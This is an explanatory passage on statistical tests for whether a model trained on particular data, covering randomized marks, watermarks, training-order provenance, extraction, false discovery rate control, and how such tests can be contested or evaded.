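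RepoMark, a method by Qu and colleagues, applies the idea to software and uses more than two versions. It renames a variable in each file, picking the new name at random from a list of plausible ones, without changing what the program does. The investigator ranks the versions of each file by loss, from lowest to highest, and adds up the published versions' ranks across files. With 20 files and ten versions of each, the expected total is 110 if the model hasn't trained on them. A total of 88 or less would then occur slightly less than 5% of the time, so an average rank of 4.4, compared with the expected 5.5, is significant at the 5% level.

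At a false positive rate of at most 5%, RepoMark detected more than 90% of the code collections that models had trained on, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method. RepoMark is designed for collections of 10 to 50 files, and long files can carry several marks. The investigator needs the model's probabilities, which a court might have to order the developer to provide. As with the identifiers, other people's copies of the code may carry the same variable names.

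In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) compare their own method with the two-version method, which they report became considerably weaker when marked images made up at most 0.1% of the training data. A weaker test misses more cases, but the limit on false accusations still holds.

### Other designs compared

Several other methods also look for traces of training, but they differ in what is random and in what a positive result supports.

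| Design | What is random | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The number on the page | The model trained on the page or a copy of it |
| Several versions | Which version the owner publishes | The model trained on the published files or copies of them |
| Text watermark | The secret key | The model trained on text written with that key |
| Data isotope | Nothing, unless the owner draws the mark at random | The model links the mark to a label |
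| Training order | The order of the developer's own data | A model or text derives from that training run |
| Verbatim extraction | Nothing | The model trained on the words, in some copy |

A text watermark uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. The owner uses a language model to write or rewrite the text with more green words than chance would produce, and a model trained on that text may become slightly biased toward green words. Zhang and colleagues consider this a sound test because the owner draws the key at random, and they report that it can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The test may suit a company that suspects a competitor of fine-tuning on its chatbot's answers, but one novelist's books are a far smaller share of a large model's training data.

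Not all watermarks are chosen at random. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms, such as "speedy" for "quick", so that models memorise the text better. This reduced the number of records needed for a significant result from about 40 to six. But the method chooses synonyms for their unpredictability and then applies ordinary membership scores, so it has the usual difficulty of finding fair comparison texts.

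*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for users to test whether a company trained face-recognition software on their photographs. Before posting the photographs, a user blends a faint pattern into some of them. These marked images are called data isotopes. A classifier trained on them may learn to associate the pattern with the user's label. To check, the user adds the pattern to pictures of other people and measures whether the probability of that label rises. Wenger and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97% on ImageNet and 89% on a Google service that trains models for customers.

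Chen and Pattabiraman dispute the method's low false positive rate. They found that Wenger and colleagues had used one procedure for marks in the training data and another for marks absent from it. When they used the same procedure for both, the false positive rate rose from 0% to more than 30%. A mark can raise a label's probability simply because it resembles something in that class, such as a striped shirt. An owner could guard against this by drawing the mark at random from a large set and ranking its effect against the others' effects. This would give the same k/N bound as for identifiers.

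### The random order of training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to test whether one model derives from another. Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than early ones. If Bob built his model from Alice's, his model should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that Alice's model trained on last.

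Alice measures the correlation between the order of her examples and their log probabilities under Bob's model. If Bob worked independently, his model has no connection with her random order, and only chance can produce a correlation. A tiny correlation is enough when there are many examples. With n examples and a correlation of ρ, the test statistic is approximately

t = ρ √n

With 100,000 examples and a correlation of 0.02, t is about 6.3, which chance would produce about once in seven billion tests.

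Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. The method also works on text alone, but Alice then has to repeat the last part of her training in several new random orders. She compares how well her original model and the retrained ones predict Bob's text. A few hundred tokens of his text can be enough.

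This test can settle some disputes that confidence alone cannot. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned version. Training order distinguishes a fine-tuned version from an independent model, because a competitor who trained on the same public data would have used a different order. But the test only checks whether a model descends from a particular training run, and it requires that run's records, so it can't help a novelist find out whether a developer used a book.

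### Verbatim extraction

Books that are already in print can't receive a random mark. In lawsuits, owners of such works have often relied on extraction instead, by getting a model to reproduce a long passage. Zhang and colleagues accept this as evidence, but on a different assumption. Nobody has drawn the passage at random, so they assume that many other continuations would have been about as plausible. If there are U plausible continuations and the investigator tries P prompts, then

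false positive rate ≲ P / U

Suppose each of the next 50 tokens could plausibly have been either of two options. There are then 2^50 possible continuations, or about 10^15. An investigator who tries 1,000 prompts has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the passage by coincidence.

The result depends heavily on the passage and the prompt. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence that it was trained on that sequence. Nor is it evidence of training if the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. For an ordinary paragraph, nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and they are not equally likely. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend short prompts and long, unpredictable passages. They note that earlier extraction studies that followed such rules reported no false positives.

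Extracting a passage from a model can rule out coincidence more convincingly than it can identify where the model got it. If forty websites have quoted a news report, a model may reproduce it without having trained on the original page. Failure to extract a passage is also weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Hayes and colleagues' test, for instance, identified training passages that their models would almost never have reproduced.

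### Accusations about many records

A low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations when an investigator tests many records. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles that a developer never used, a test with a rate of 1% will flag about 100 of them. The publisher may therefore want to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged records that are wrong. (Qu and colleagues also use the abbreviation FDR, but for "false detection rate", which is the ordinary false positive rate.)

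The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The investigator first gives each article a p-value by comparing its score with the scores of known non-members:

p = (1 + number of non-members with at least as high a score) / (1 + number of non-members)

The investigator then sorts the articles from the smallest p-value to the largest. For M articles and a target rate q, the investigator finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i / M, and flags the first i articles. For the investigator to flag 20 of 1,000 articles with a target of 5%, the twentieth p-value must be at most 0.001.

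This requires a large comparison group. With 3,865 non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,866, or about 0.00026. When testing 1,000 articles with a target of 5%, the procedure therefore flags either none or at least six.

The p-values are also not independent, because they all use the same non-members. If those are unusually hard to predict, every article will look suspicious. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, adjust the p-values for this dependence, and their adjustment works with many existing attacks. It still requires non-members from the same distribution as the records under test, so Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to control the share of false identifications in a set. It notes that methods that control the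 error for each record need at least one reference model, and describes them as unsuitable for the pre-training data of language models.

Banaei and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under very favourable conditions, with 3,865 well-matched non-members and a nearly perfect reference model. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, their main score identified no members, even when half of the documents under test were members. A refined score, which allows for the noise in each document's score, identified 54 of 4,832. When members made up 5% or less of the documents, it identified essentially none.

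Short, formulaic texts were easier to identify as training data. When Banaei and colleagues tested each source separately, with half of the documents being members of the training set, the main score correctly identified 617 members and wrongly flagged 17 non-members. Of the 617, 593 were Stack Exchange posts.

Even when a procedure works, it controls only the average share of flagged articles that are wrongly flagged. If it flags 100 articles at a false discovery rate of 5%, about five are likely to be wrong, and the publisher doesn't know which ones.

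### Contesting a result

An accused developer can challenge a test's error rate, as in Rezaei and Liu's courtroom scenario, or offer another explanation of how the model was produced. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) study the second option in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* The developer presents what they call a proof of repudiation, a training log in which other records replace the disputed one. A third party then checks that each step leads to nearly the same model as it did in the original training.

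Researchers could produce valid logs of training without a given image for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. All of these images were in the training data, so such a log doesn't prove that the developer left a record out. It only shows that the developer could have obtained almost the same model without that record. A court should therefore be wary of a log that the developer could have prepared after the accusation.

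The method failed for unusual records because no combination of other records had the same effect on the model. That failure may help owners who use random identifiers, which are unusual by design, but Kong and colleagues tested only images.

People can also mislead a test by changing the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that altered training texts can make membership tests mistake used texts for unused ones and unused texts for used ones. Several tests did much worse than guessing. Loosening the definition of membership to include close variants of a text didn't solve the problem. The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's accuracy on normal data and its resistance to such changes. The developer could make these changes, but so could an author with a grievance, by planting misleading text on the public websites that supply much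 training data. The experiments used fine-tuning, so the effect on a full pre-training run is less certain.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who paraphrases copyrighted texts before training on them. They fine-tuned language models on paraphrases and ran nine membership tests with the original texts. The tests became much less accurate, though some evidence of the originals remained in certain settings. Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot settle a copyright dispute on their own, and note that a 2025 US federal ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on technical analysis of its model.

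Random identifiers are also vulnerable to interference, which can cause missed detections or false accusations. A developer who paraphrases a page will probably remove its identifier, so the test will miss the use of the page, but the bound on false accusations still holds. If somebody copies the identifier onto other websites, a developer who avoided the original page may still train on the identifier, which may then rank first among a billion alternatives.
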